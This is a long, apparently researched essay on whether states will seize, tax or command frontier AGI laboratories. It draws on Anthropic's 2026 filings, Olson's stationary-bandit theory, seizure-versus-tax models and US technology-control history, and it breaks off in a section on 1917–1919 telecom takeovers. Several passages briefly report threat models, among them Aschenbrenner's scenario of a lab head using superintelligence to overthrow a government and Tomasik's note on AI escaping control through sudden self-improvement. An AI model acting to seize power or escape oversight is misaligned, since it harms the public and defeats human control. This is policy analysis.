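# Can Government Be Kept Out of AGI Research?

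## What would it mean to keep government out of AGI research?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at human level or above. The best-known companies trying to build it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, belong to private shareholders, and some people have long wanted to keep governments out of the research. Some of them fear that a state would use AGI as a weapon or for surveillance, or would build it carelessly in a race with another state. Others distrust political control of technology in general. Adam Thierer complains in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings the same calls for central management or public ownership.

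The usual objection to keeping government out of AGI research is that it is impossible, because a state will seize, direct or tax any research that becomes productive enough, whatever the researchers do. Appropriation here means a state taking control, use or proceeds of other people's work, whether by seizure, command, classification, tax or ownership stake. Exclusion means any arrangement meant to deny a state control of research. The most complete kind of appropriation is nationalization, the transfer of a company or its main assets to state ownership, which some people now advocate. Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Some writers use the term soft nationalization for a less complete kind, in which state control grows through many partial measures while ownership stays private.

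### What a frontier laboratory consists of

A frontier laboratory is a company or institute that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Its makeup matters because a state can seize only the parts of a laboratory that it can find and hold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is unusually easy to study because it had to publish a prospectus before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

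Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the commentator Zvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its researchers have unwritten know-how, and they can resign or emigrate, so taking over the company would not by itself give a government their best work. But some of what they know may be passing into the models. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. That is the company's own figure, and it measures code rather than ideas, but if the trend is real, a state that held the models would depend less on the staff.

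Algorithms, the methods a laboratory uses to design and train its models, exist as code and as ideas in people's heads. A laboratory can keep them secret for a while, but anyone who has them can copy them, and no one can take them back once they are published.

Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI models, and nobody can copy a data center or smuggle it across a border. Mint reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute, with about half due by 2030. Much of the hardware belongs to other firms. Zvi cites planned spending of $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft. A government that wanted to halt Anthropic's training could go to those firms. It also could not easily take the research machines without affecting the rest of the business. Tom's Hardware's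 *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that less than a third of the $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, and that the company runs all its chips as one shared pool.

All this spending produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which anyone with access can copy like any other data. A thief or an agency that copies them leaves the original in place, so the owner may never know. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make such theft harder. Isolation helps protect the weights from thieves and foreign spies, but not from a lawful order served on the company. Some developers instead release open weights, which anyone may download and run. In either case, the weights are of little use without chips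 to run them on, and frontier models need a great many chips.

Money is probably the part of AGI research that a state can reach most easily. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and another $19.3 billion in short-term investments, which a government can tax or freeze. The company's defenses against capture protect control of the company rather than its money. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by the seven founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust of financially disinterested members elects a majority of the board. These rules can stop an impatient shareholder, but they are a weaker barrier to government because they rest on Delaware corporate law and so depend on a government's goodwill.

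### Five things a state may want

People who argue about government "taking over" AGI often mean different things, and a laboratory may be able to refuse the government one of them while granting another.

A state may want *knowledge* of what the researchers are doing and how close they are to AGI. It may want *use* of the models for its own purposes, as any customer does. It may want a *share of the proceeds*, which it can collect by taxing the laboratory or holding its stock, without understanding the technology. It may want *command*, the power to decide what the laboratory trains and releases, and when. And it may want *denial*, which means keeping the work from rivals, criminals or the public, even if it has no plans to use the work itself.

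Anthropic's dealings with the US government in 2026 show how separate these can be. In February the government moved to give up its use of the company's models when the president ordered federal agencies to stop using them and the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In June the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers to be sure of complying, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). This was denial, and it affected many more people than foreigners, but no official had to take possession of any weights. The department later lifted the restrictions.

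Some laboratories now invite two of the five, knowledge and command. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the risks of AI depend on those who build it and "the societies that govern it". An Axios report, which Ya Libnan reprinted as *AI leaders beg* (2026), lists his suggestions for legislation: mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the laboratories, and government authority to block training or releases. The first three would give the state knowledge, and the last would give it a veto, which is a good part of command. None of them would transfer ownership or profits. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but startups cannot. So the leader of a frontier laboratory can ask for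 more government involvement without wanting the state to take the laboratory or its profits, and anyone at the frontier who still wants to keep government out usually wants to keep it out of something in particular.

### Four ways to shut the state out

*Secrecy* keeps the state from knowing that there is anything to take. While it lasts, it also prevents every other kind of government involvement. It works well for algorithms and weights, but a data center is hard to hide.

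*Publication* has almost the opposite effect. Researchers who release their methods and weights let every government learn about and use their work, but they also make denial very hard and leave little that a government could get only by seizing it. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who were building an open-source AGI project called OpenCog, favored openness partly because they distrusted self-appointed elites.

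*Relocation*, or exit, means moving people, money or work to another jurisdiction. People and model weights can move within hours, but the chips stay where they are, and the new jurisdiction also has a government.

The fourth option is *refusal*, in which researchers stay where they are, in plain view, and decline to sell to the government, hand anything over to it or obey it. Unlike the other three, it involves no hiding or moving, so it depends on courts, public opinion and how badly the state needs willing staff.

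### Where the claim that exclusion must fail comes from

In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Center on Long-Term Risk, December 2013), Brian Tomasik argued that AI threatens national security and that only very naive armed forces would leave such research in private hands permanently. He wrote that the American military would eventually "confiscate the project from Google or Facebook", unless it had already secretly pulled ahead of them. He granted that the government as a whole is slow with computers but cited the National Security Agency and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as exceptions.

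He also described three ways AGI might escape government control. The AI might improve itself so suddenly that no one saw it coming, though that would depend on lucky timing rather than any arrangement. The developers might work in secret for long enough, which gets harder as surveillance improves. Or they might find a safe-haven country, though he suspected that other countries would stop them, much as they try to suppress terrorism. He concluded that it was "reasonably likely" that governments would end up in control, or at least in close partnership with Google, which is a milder claim than the word "confiscate" suggests.

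Tomasik cited Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, who had written that governments, once serious, were "likely to out-resource any private company". A determined government could still outspend any company, but spending the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project would no longer be enough. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the cost of that project, which built the first atomic bombs, at 0.4% of US GDP. The same share of today's US economy of a little over $30 trillion would be around $125 billion, and Anthropic alone had more than that in cash and short-term investments last June. As the cost of outspending companies rises, taking what others have already paid for looks more attractive.

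Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how government might become involved. In a passage that Carrigan reprints in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, Bostrom writes that intelligence agencies were not yet looking very hard, but would probably begin to monitor the people working on superintelligence once prestigious scientists commonly believed it might be near. A project that made enough progress "could then be promptly nationalized". Bostrom thought it much easier to watch the few best-funded projects than to stop all work everywhere, because AI research needed "only a personal computer" and some of the theory needed only pen and paper. He was right about theory, but frontier training now requires far more than a personal computer, which makes it easier to monitor.

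Carrigan, a critic of Bostrom, finds the passage politically naive, mainly because it assumes that technology firms are outside the national security apparatus. If they are already partly inside it, there may be no single dramatic moment when the state becomes involved.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how such a project might work or fail, says the idea moved from the specialist literature into the mainstream in June 2024, when the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published a manifesto predicting one. A US commission on economic and security relations with China later recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI.

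Hendrycks and colleagues write that governments see AI as a means to military dominance and, in a now often-quoted line, that "attempts to exclude government involvement cannot change this reality". This claim is narrower than Tomasik's prediction. It means that excluding government will not make AI unimportant to national security, which leaves open whether some exclusions could last. Most of their remedies also aim to deny access to AI. They compare AI chips to uranium, and want states to track shipments and inventories and laboratories to guard their weights. They also expect rival states to sabotage any project that threatens to dominate them, a danger missing from Tomasik's picture of a military and a company. A laboratory that shut out its own government would still have to deal with those states, without an army of its own.

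### A forecast in the other direction

*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) predicted that governments would not manage to control AGI. It imagined an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that makes human-level AGI look plainly within reach to the public and to politicians. Before that moment, a ban would restrict ordinary, useful software, because no one could draw a line between narrow AI and the beginnings of AGI; a workshop of a dozen experts had tried to devise tests and reached no definitive conclusion. After it, countries that declined to join a ban would race ahead while diplomats negotiated. Monitoring AGI work would be "next to impossible", because it would not leave physical traces that other nations could detect from afar, as nuclear tests do.

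The point about monitoring has held up poorly, at least at the frontier, where training now depends on enormous purchases from a handful of suppliers. It may become valid again if better algorithms let small groups do with a few machines what today takes a data center. The Commerce Department solved the problem of definition crudely in June 2026 by restricting two products by name, which required no theory of general intelligence. The forecast about legislation has held up better. In December, Axios found no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay asking for oversight.

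But the prediction was about bans, and a ban is nearly the opposite of a seizure. Goertzel and Pitt thought the value of AGI would be "too obvious" for any state to forgo it, which is a reason to expect states to want it for themselves. Tomasik quotes the philosopher David Chalmers reporting a similar view from the West Point military academy, where the cadets and staff he spoke to did not think the US would prevent the creation of advanced AI, because a foreign power would then get it first. Goertzel and Pitt also doubted that a closed group could keep an AGI safe, and listed "brute force being inflicted by some outside party" among the things that could go wrong. They did not name the government as that party, though it is an obvious candidate.

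### The argument in steps

Put together, the case against exclusion runs like this:

1. AGI research becomes very valuable, to armies as well as to markets.
2. A state that can reach the work notices this before the researchers finish.
3. That state has the legal and physical power to take the work.
4. Taking pays: the state expects to gain more by appropriation than by leaving the researchers alone.
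5. No exclusion regime holds. Secrecy, publication, relocation and refusal all give way, whether researchers use them singly or together.

Therefore the state appropriates the work.

Premise 5 is less independent of premises 2, 3 and 4 than it looks. Secrecy is meant to make premise 2 false, relocation and refusal to make premise 3 false, and publication mostly to make premise 4 false, since there is less to gain from seizing what anyone can download. Premise 5 adds that none of these attempts lasts long enough to matter.

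The strength of the conclusion depends on what "take" means. If it means tax, hardly anyone would dispute the conclusion, since profitable companies pay taxes everywhere. If it means command over what the researchers train, each premise has to establish much more, and evidence that states always tax success does not help. The word "must" is also stronger than anything in the early sources. Tomasik called government control reasonably likely, and Bostrom wrote only that a promising project *could* be nationalized.

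Premise 4 has had the least attention. Bostrom goes straight from a project's progress to its nationalization without considering whether progress would continue under the new owner. Tomasik worries that governments would botch safety, but his evidence that they could do the research is the Manhattan Project, the Space Race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The US government started all three itself rather than confiscating them from people who were already doing well, so they are weak evidence of what happens to research after a state confiscates it.

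## When does a state gain by taking productive work?

Bostrom and Tomasik assumed that a state would gain by taking over successful AGI research. Economists and political scientists have studied the general question for decades, mostly by looking at harvests, mines and taxpayers, and their findings cast doubt on the idea that states take whatever becomes productive enough. Some productive work has stayed out of rulers' reach for centuries, and rulers have often had selfish reasons to tax owners rather than seize their property.

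### The bandit who settles down

In the 1920s, the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory and used his army to put down bandits. Most people under him apparently preferred him to the bandits. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) asked why people would prefer a thief who stays. He argued that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind. People who expect this produce very little, so the bandits end up poor too. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out does better by taking only part of what people make, because they then keep producing. He also gains by paying for public order, as long as it raises the income he taxes.

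Olson's stationary bandit is as selfish as a roving one. He raises the tax until a further increase would shrink the economy so much that he would collect less. That point depends on how people respond to the tax, and a hypothetical example gives an idea of the range.

Suppose people would produce 100 a year without taxes, and a tax at rate t leaves a taxable base of 100 × (1 − t)^e. The exponent e measures how readily people respond to the tax by working less, hiding income or leaving. The ruler collects 100 × t × (1 − t)^e. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − t = et, so he collects the most at t = 1/(1 + e). If e is 1, his best rate is 50% and he gets 25. If e is 4, his best rate is 20% and he gets about 8, compared with about 3 at a 50% rate. If e is 0, the base cannot shrink and he can take everything.

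The damage a ruler will do also depends on how much of it he bears. Olson calculated that a ruler who receives a third of the country's income will keep taxing until the last dollar he collects reduces that income by three, because only one of those three would have been his. A majority in a democracy also earns money in the market, so it bears more of the loss and stops sooner. A lobby whose members earn less than 1% of the national income has no reason to stop until the damage is a hundred times its own gain. Olson was writing about redistribution, but the arithmetic applies to AGI research too. In practice, a ministry or an agency would take over the laboratory, and an agency that wants a model for its own missions loses almost nothing when the company stops paying taxes.

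Whether a ruler gains by taking productive work also depends on how far ahead he looks. Olson wrote that an autocrat who cares only about getting through the next year gains by seizing any convenient asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year. He may promise never to do so, but investors know that no judge can hold him to the promise. Elected leaders may have even shorter careers than dictators, but Olson thought that in secure democracies, independent courts and an orderly succession keep property rights from depending on how long one politician expects to last.

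The economist Tyler Cowen objected in *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) that much of this treats the settled bandit as a kind of profit-maximizer, which Stalin and Mao were not. Olson had already granted part of this. He wrote that the harm autocrats do comes mostly from their appetite for military power, prestige and territory, but he argued that they still need a productive economy to pay for tanks. Cowen's objection probably matters more for AGI than for grain or steel, because a ruler who believed that AGI would itself be the decisive weapon might want the laboratory regardless of the effect on revenue.

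### Grain and cassava

Olson explained why a ruler holds back, but he assumed that there was something to collect. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022), in *The Origin of the State*, argue that states began because farmers grew crops that a tax collector could carry away, a property they call appropriability. They reject the usual account, which goes back to Adam Smith and makes the same assumption as Olson. In that account, states began because farming produced more food than farmers needed, and the surplus fed kings and soldiers.

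Farmers harvest cereals in a short season and have to store them to eat through the year. Grain keeps well and holds a lot of energy for its weight. Farmers can dig up cassava, a root, in any month, but it rots soon afterwards. Roots and tubers are also about 70% water, so they are heavy to haul to a distant capital. Mayshar and colleagues quote the political scientist James C. Scott, who wrote in 2017 that "History records no cassava states", although Scott did not question the theory that surplus came first.

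On their account, a state can begin without any surplus. If a tax collector takes grain from farmers who grow just enough to live on, the population shrinks over time. With fewer people working the same land, each farmer grows more, so the tax eventually creates a surplus large enough to feed the collector. In their formal model, farmers also choose what to plant, and they accept the risk of growing taxable grain only where it yields enough more than tubers to make up for the loss. A state can exist only where that advantage is large enough for taxes to cover the cost of keeping bandits away.

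Mayshar and colleagues had no controlled trial to draw on, so they ran several imperfect tests. Using a catalog of more than 1,200 pre-colonial societies, they estimated that growing cereals led to considerably more complex hierarchies. To rule out that hierarchy had led people to plant grain, they relied on how well the local land suited cereals compared with roots. Land productivity by itself had no positive effect, and societies that lived on roots or tubers were about as hierarchical as those that did not farm at all. They also studied the centuries after Columbus, when crops crossed the Atlantic in both directions. Hierarchy grew where the new crops gave cereals a bigger advantage over roots, but an increase in what the land could produce was not enough by itself.

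The catalog is not a random sample and mostly describes the 18th and 19th centuries, and some unmeasured feature of geography could explain several of the results. But the same pattern appears in the locations of ancient cities and in dated archaeological sites, which makes an accident less likely. Escaping the state also had a drawback for farmers. In the University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022), Mayshar calls good land for roots "a curse of plenty" because it prevented states from emerging and held back economic development.

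So the claim that a state will take any research that becomes productive *enough* is incomplete, because the state must also be able to seize the work. A modern government has more ways to collect than an ancient one. It can tax a cassava farmer through his bank account and a laboratory through its revenue, without touching the crop or the models. Taking the research itself is closer to hauling away the harvest. Model weights are like grain in that they are compact and they keep, and they are even easier to copy than grain is to cart away. What researchers know is more like cassava. Their colleagues draw on it as needed, and much of it is useless without the people who have it.

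### Owners who can leave

Those people can also move. Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, argued that a government that needs money may do better to bargain with the people it wants to tax than to squeeze them. If it defers to their wishes on policy, they will pay more willingly. Owners of more mobile assets can get a better bargain. Bates and Lien built their model around the rise of parliaments in Western Europe, and some owners in it can use the market to "defect from the tax-levying state". In the tax example above, mobile property means a high e, which lowers the ruler's best rate from 50% to 20%, and he has a lot to gain from persuading the owners to stay.

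According to research summarized by the Scholars Strategy Network, England in the 1200s, where parliament first took shape, would now strike most people as repressive and extractive. Parliament was effective there because the crown and the privileged elites depended on each other for money, not because a weak king faced strong subjects. If this is right, researchers who can leave may get better terms from a government without getting any say over its policy.

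Even a good bargain does not always last. In 1971 Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain" between a foreign company and its host country. While the company is still deciding where to dig a mine, it can ask for low taxes and generous promises. Once it has dug the mine, it cannot move it, and the government can raise its share. Economists call the general difficulty the hold-up problem. After someone has made an investment they cannot recover, another party can demand better terms, and investors who foresee this invest less.

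Data centers fit this description well. Suppose one costs $10 billion to build, earns $4 billion a year and costs $1 billion a year to run. Nobody would build it under a levy of $2.9 billion a year. Once it is built, though, the owner will keep running it under the same levy, because $100 million a year is better than nothing. So e is close to zero for the finished building and very high for the next one. The government collects a windfall now but loses future data centers, which are built elsewhere or not at all.

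The benefit of seizing AI hardware would fade sooner than the benefit of seizing a mine, because chips lose their value much faster. Most of the spending is also still to come. Anthropic's long-term commitments are mostly for compute it has yet to pay for, so much of what a state might want to take in 2030 does not exist yet. Investors who expected a seizure would have time to withhold their money.

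### To tax or to seize

In another constructed example, a laboratory produces output worth 1 every year. The state can either tax that output at rate t forever or seize the laboratory. If it seizes the laboratory, it keeps all of the first year's output but gets only a fraction k of that amount each year afterwards, because some researchers quit and investors stay away. The state values income next year at d times the same income now, so an impatient state has a low d.

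Taxing is worth t + td + td² and so on, which adds up to t/(1 − d). Seizing is worth 1 + dk/(1 − d). Multiplying both by (1 − d) shows that seizure pays when

(1 − d) + dk > t.

A fairly patient state, with d = 0.9, that taxes at 40% gains by seizing only if k is above one third. At the same tax rate, an impatient state with d = 0.5 gains whatever k is, even if the laboratory never produces anything again, because the first year's output is worth more to it than all the future tax. As d approaches 1, the first year's output matters less and less, and the value k must exceed for the state to gain approaches t.

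| Patience (d) | Tax rate (t) | Seizure pays if k is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40% | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 40% | any k, even 0 |

A higher tax makes seizure less attractive, since the state already gets more by leaving the owners alone. If a laboratory pays almost no tax, a government would lose little tax revenue by seizing it.

The example holds output constant, which describes a frontier laboratory poorly. If output would instead grow by 5% a year under private owners and stay flat after a seizure, the patient state with the 40% tax would need k to be about 0.7 of the first year's output. A government that expects rapid progress therefore has a good financial reason not to seize the laboratory, unless it thinks the progress would continue without the present owners.

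The three main parts of a laboratory affect k differently. Compute would keep working after a seizure if the technicians stayed, but it would lose value as the chips aged, and the state would have to pay for new ones. The weights of finished models correspond to the first year's output. The state gets all of that at once, and finished models work without the people who trained them, though they lose value as competitors release better ones. Later models depend on the researchers, who can leave. If most of a laboratory's value lies in models it has yet to train, k depends largely on them. How much research has survived government takeovers in practice is a historical question, but as long as the best researchers are scarce and free to leave, a financially minded state has reason to treat them well.

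### When the models do the research

If AI can do researchers' work, they lose this protection, and research becomes less like cassava and more like grain, which is easier to seize. A state that seized the compute and the weights would also control the AI systems doing most of the research, which could not resign, so k would rise. The growth penalty in the example would shrink too, because progress would continue under the new owner.

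In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which rated the company's research and development work by how much of it AI did, using a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale starts at AL0, with no AI involvement. At AL3 a model "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, solve it and deploy the solution with no human involved. In August Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

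Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that no standard method exists and that using AI systems to judge AI-generated work carries a risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its models are capable.

We can't determine k from this index, even if the ratings are accurate. Work rated "Leads" still includes a human supervisor, and some of that 26% might stop if the supervisors quit. But supervisors may be easier to replace than inventors. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the system that reviews their work afterwards passed only about 50 high-priority cases a week to humans. A government could probably find people to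 review those cases. It would have more trouble finding people who know which experiments are worth running, and the index does not measure how scarce they are.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access to Anthropic's internal data that autumn. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi relays METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research.

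But research that is faster with the staff in place might not continue without them. To estimate k, an outsider would want to know which steps still need people. Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A government with inspectors inside the laboratory might therefore learn before the public that it no longer needed the researchers.

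Leopold Aschenbrenner had noticed the same effect, but as a threat to the government. In *The Project* (2024), a chapter of his manifesto *Situational Awareness*, he warned that the head of a private laboratory with superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human) might be able to overthrow the US government. He added in a footnote that the head would not need the employees' cooperation, since AI would mostly have replaced them by then. A government that seized the laboratory would not need their cooperation either, and one that feared such a coup would have a reason to seize it first.

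### Taking at a loss

A state that fears a coup or a foreign rival may take over a laboratory even if it expects to lose money. *America's Superintelligence Project*, for example, asserts that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier laboratories and calls the stakes too high to leave things as they are.

To include this motive in the seizure example, let s be the yearly value that the state puts on control for security's sake, as a share of the laboratory's output. The state then gains from seizure when (1 − d) + dk + s > t. Suppose the patient state with the 40% tax expects to ruin the laboratory, so that k is only 0.1. Seizure would then bring in less than the tax, but the state will still go ahead if it values control at more than 21% of a year's output. A government that thinks AGI could decide a war would value it at far more than that.

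However, the size of s can depend on k. A state that only wants to keep a model away from terrorists does not mind if the research stops, but a state racing a rival does, because it needs a working laboratory to compete. So when security is the motive, damaging the research is safest if the state only wants to deny others the model, and much riskier if it wants the next model for itself.

Aschenbrenner thought the racing motive would prevail. He insisted that his main claim was descriptive, and that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028 whether or not anyone liked it. He expected officials to realize that superintelligence could make the existing American arsenal obsolete, and that a lead of a few months could be decisive. A frightening demonstration, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories, might prompt them to act. He thought security alone made the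 project necessary, because no private company could protect its weights from the full force of Chinese espionage. The core team of a few hundred researchers would therefore move to a secure site, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave.

He thought the government's relationship with the laboratories might look like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and that the laboratories might "voluntarily" merge. He did not expect soldiers to march into the offices. Private companies would be free to pursue civilian uses once the danger had passed. In the vocabulary of appropriation, he was predicting command and denial, but not necessarily a transfer of ownership.

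Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes on economics, replied a month later. He accepted that soaring investment would produce AGI and that AGI would be essential to military competition. But he pointed out that electricity is just as essential, since every tank and missile depends on it. Nobody launched a Manhattan Project for electricity, steel, explosives or computing, and governments mostly remain customers for all of them. A foreign power that buys electricity still cannot build a stealth bomber without the right engineers and blueprints. The state can therefore leave most of the supply chain open and guard only the last few steps. Nuclear weapons, an example Aschenbrenner relied on heavily, are an exception among military technologies.

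Tabarrok expected AGI to be more like electricity, a general input that armies would have to combine with their own tools and secret information. He cited as evidence Aschenbrenner's observation that language models were "hobbled" without extra software. GPT-4 on its own solved about 2% of a set of real programming problems, while Devin, a product that wrapped a model in such software, solved between 14% and 23%.

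The two men agree about premise 1, that AGI will be enormously valuable to armies, and neither doubts that the American government would notice this or have the power to act. They disagree about premise 4. Aschenbrenner thinks the state can get the security it wants only by controlling the general-purpose model. Tabarrok thinks it can buy access to the model like any other customer and protect its own applications. If Tabarrok is right, the state gets s whether or not it seizes the laboratory, so s drops out of the comparison. The choice then depends only on money, and a patient state usually makes more by taxing the laboratory than by seizing it.

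Tabarrok's evidence about hobbled models is weaker now. A model that completes most of a research task from a high-level prompt needs much less added to it than GPT-4 did, and the software around it is fairly easy to copy. A thief with the weights and enough chips also has far more than someone who steals one component of a bomber. As models become more capable on their own, the state has fewer secret last steps to guard and more reason to worry about the model itself. The Commerce Department's restrictions of June 2026 fit this pattern because they applied to two named models rather than to particular military uses.

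Aschenbrenner's argument from espionage supports guarding the weights and vetting the people who can reach them, but a government could require both of a private company. To show that the state would gain by running the research itself, he also needs his claim that nobody could trust a private chief executive with superintelligence. Governments already contract private companies to build bombers and missiles, though, as he notes, they have never let one keep a finished nuclear weapon.

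## How often have governments taken control of important technologies, and how did the work fare?

Whether a state gains by seizing a laboratory depends largely on k, the fraction of the output that survives the takeover. No one can measure k for a frontier laboratory in advance, but governments have been taking over technical work for more than a century, and historians and economists have studied some of the results. As a rough estimate, the US government has ended up in charge of anywhere from about a quarter to more than three quarters of important technologies, depending on which ones are counted.

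### Counting inventions

*Will the US Government Control the First AGI*, an exploratory study on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, gives a figure near the low end. It uses researcher Bill Anderson-Samways's unpublished list of 27.5 innovations from 1886 to 2023. The list covers general-purpose technologies, ambitious projects that scientists set out to complete, and inventions with both civilian and military uses. An innovation counts as government-controlled if the US government could make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying it. Ordinary regulation does not qualify.

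By that standard, the government controlled 7.7 of the 27.5 inventions, or 28%. The count is fractional because several parties shared some inventions. The electronic computer of 1943, for example, counts as one third under US control.

| Innovations | Number | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| During the world wars and the Cold War | 15.5 | 5.37 | 35% |
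| In other years | 12 | 2.33 | 19% |
| Costing over $1 billion, scaled to today's economy | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Costing less | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

An expensive technology developed during a contest with China would seem to belong in the rows with the higher rates, but the table has very few cases. If each innovation were an independent draw, the standard error of the 28% would be the square root of 0.28 × 0.72 / 27.5, or about 0.086, and the usual 95% interval would run from 11% to 45%. The gaps between the groups are even less certain. The rates for war and peace differ by 15 percentage points, give or take 33. Among the expensive projects, recoding one of the three government cases as private would lower the rate to 25%, almost the same as for the cheaper ones.

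The coding is also loose. The airplane scores zero because the Wright brothers did not work for the government, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman were building aircraft to government order during the Second World War. A critic pointed this out, and the study's author replied that the labels were imperfect but should be reasonable on average. They may be, but the example matters for AGI because a government can leave an invention to private people and still dominate the technology a generation later. The answer therefore depends on which stage one looks at, and the study concedes that it does not pick the same stage for every technology. It also notes that its list omits the gene-editing method CRISPR and the F-35 fighter.

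The list also includes things invented outside the United States, such as the automobile. These lower the figure because the US government had nothing to do with them, so they count as zero. Leaving them out would better show what the government does about technology developed on its own soil.

### A workshop of forecasters

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025) compiled 35 American innovations and sorted them into five overlapping classes. The government led 40% of the general-purpose technologies, 57% of the dual-use ones, 63% of the ambitious science and engineering projects and 78% of the megaprojects (those that cost more than 0.1% of GDP). It led only 23% of the historically important AI systems. AGI arguably belongs in all five classes, so these frequencies do not settle whether the government would lead its development.

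The two researchers showed this data to eleven people in a three-hour online workshop. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy, whose experience included the Defense Department, the CIA, a national laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two major AI companies. The researchers asked them to forecast who would build the first "AIR-10", an AI system that makes leading research teams working on algorithms and new architectures progress ten times as fast. In principle, one could test for it by giving some teams ten weeks without any AI from after 2022, giving others one week with the new system, and asking judges to compare the results without knowing which was which.

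A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model to use as it saw fit. Participants gave an average probability of 34% that such a project would be the first to build AIR-10, assuming someone in the United States builds it by the end of 2035. The policy experts said 40% and the forecasters 28%.

| Form of government-led project | Average probability |
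|---|---|
| The government coordinates two or more laboratories in a consortium | 14% |
| One private laboratory builds it under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government laboratory builds it from beginning to end | 4% |
| The government nationalizes a private project midway | 4% |
| The government legally compels a private laboratory to build it | 3% |

The participants were very unsure of these numbers. Their 90% ranges for the total averaged 11% to 61%, and the discussion changed them very little. The historical data raised most people's estimates somewhat, but they stayed well below the 59% that a simple model gave with all five classes weighted equally. Four participants thought the government would rather support private companies than lead, and four thought AIR-10 might arrive before a slow-moving government had organized a project. If the government did lead a project, the participants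 put the chance of military or intelligence control at 46%.

### Starting a project or seizing one

Nationalization and legal compulsion, the two coercive forms, make up 7 of the 34 percentage points. So people who expected the government to lead mostly expected it to do so with the laboratories' consent. One participant pointed out that the historical data contained no nationalizations. The government had usually formed a consortium or hired contractors.

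The forecasts also leave out what may be the most likely kind of takeover. Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire an AI system after a company had built it, once officials realized what it could do. Two said the same about nationalization, since officials might not recognize an important training run until they saw the results. Neither kind of takeover would count under the workshop's definition, because the government would not have led the development. For the same reason, nothing the US government did to Anthropic in 2026 would count, although switching off two models for every customer was a significant intervention.

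The 28% and 34% figures mostly describe projects that a government starts or commissions, so it is a mistake to cite either as the chance that a state will take over AGI research. Evidence about what happens when a government takes over work already under way has to come from individual episodes, several of which date from the two world wars.

### Radio and telephones, 1917 to 1919

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, President Woodrow Wilson put the country's radio stations under the Navy. The Navy ran the commercial stations it wanted, closed others and ordered amateurs off the air. In July 1918 Congress let Wilson take over the telephone and telegraph systems too. Albert Burleson, the postmaster general, who had for years wanted the Post Office to own those systems, took charge of them on August 1.

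Little changed for most telephone users except the price. AT&T, the dominant company, negotiated compensation from the government. Its shareholders kept their stock, and its managers continued to run the network. Burleson introduced a charge for new connections and raised long-distance rates, but the government still lost money. In April 1919, telephone operators in New England went on strike over wages that Burleson's department had been slow to settle.

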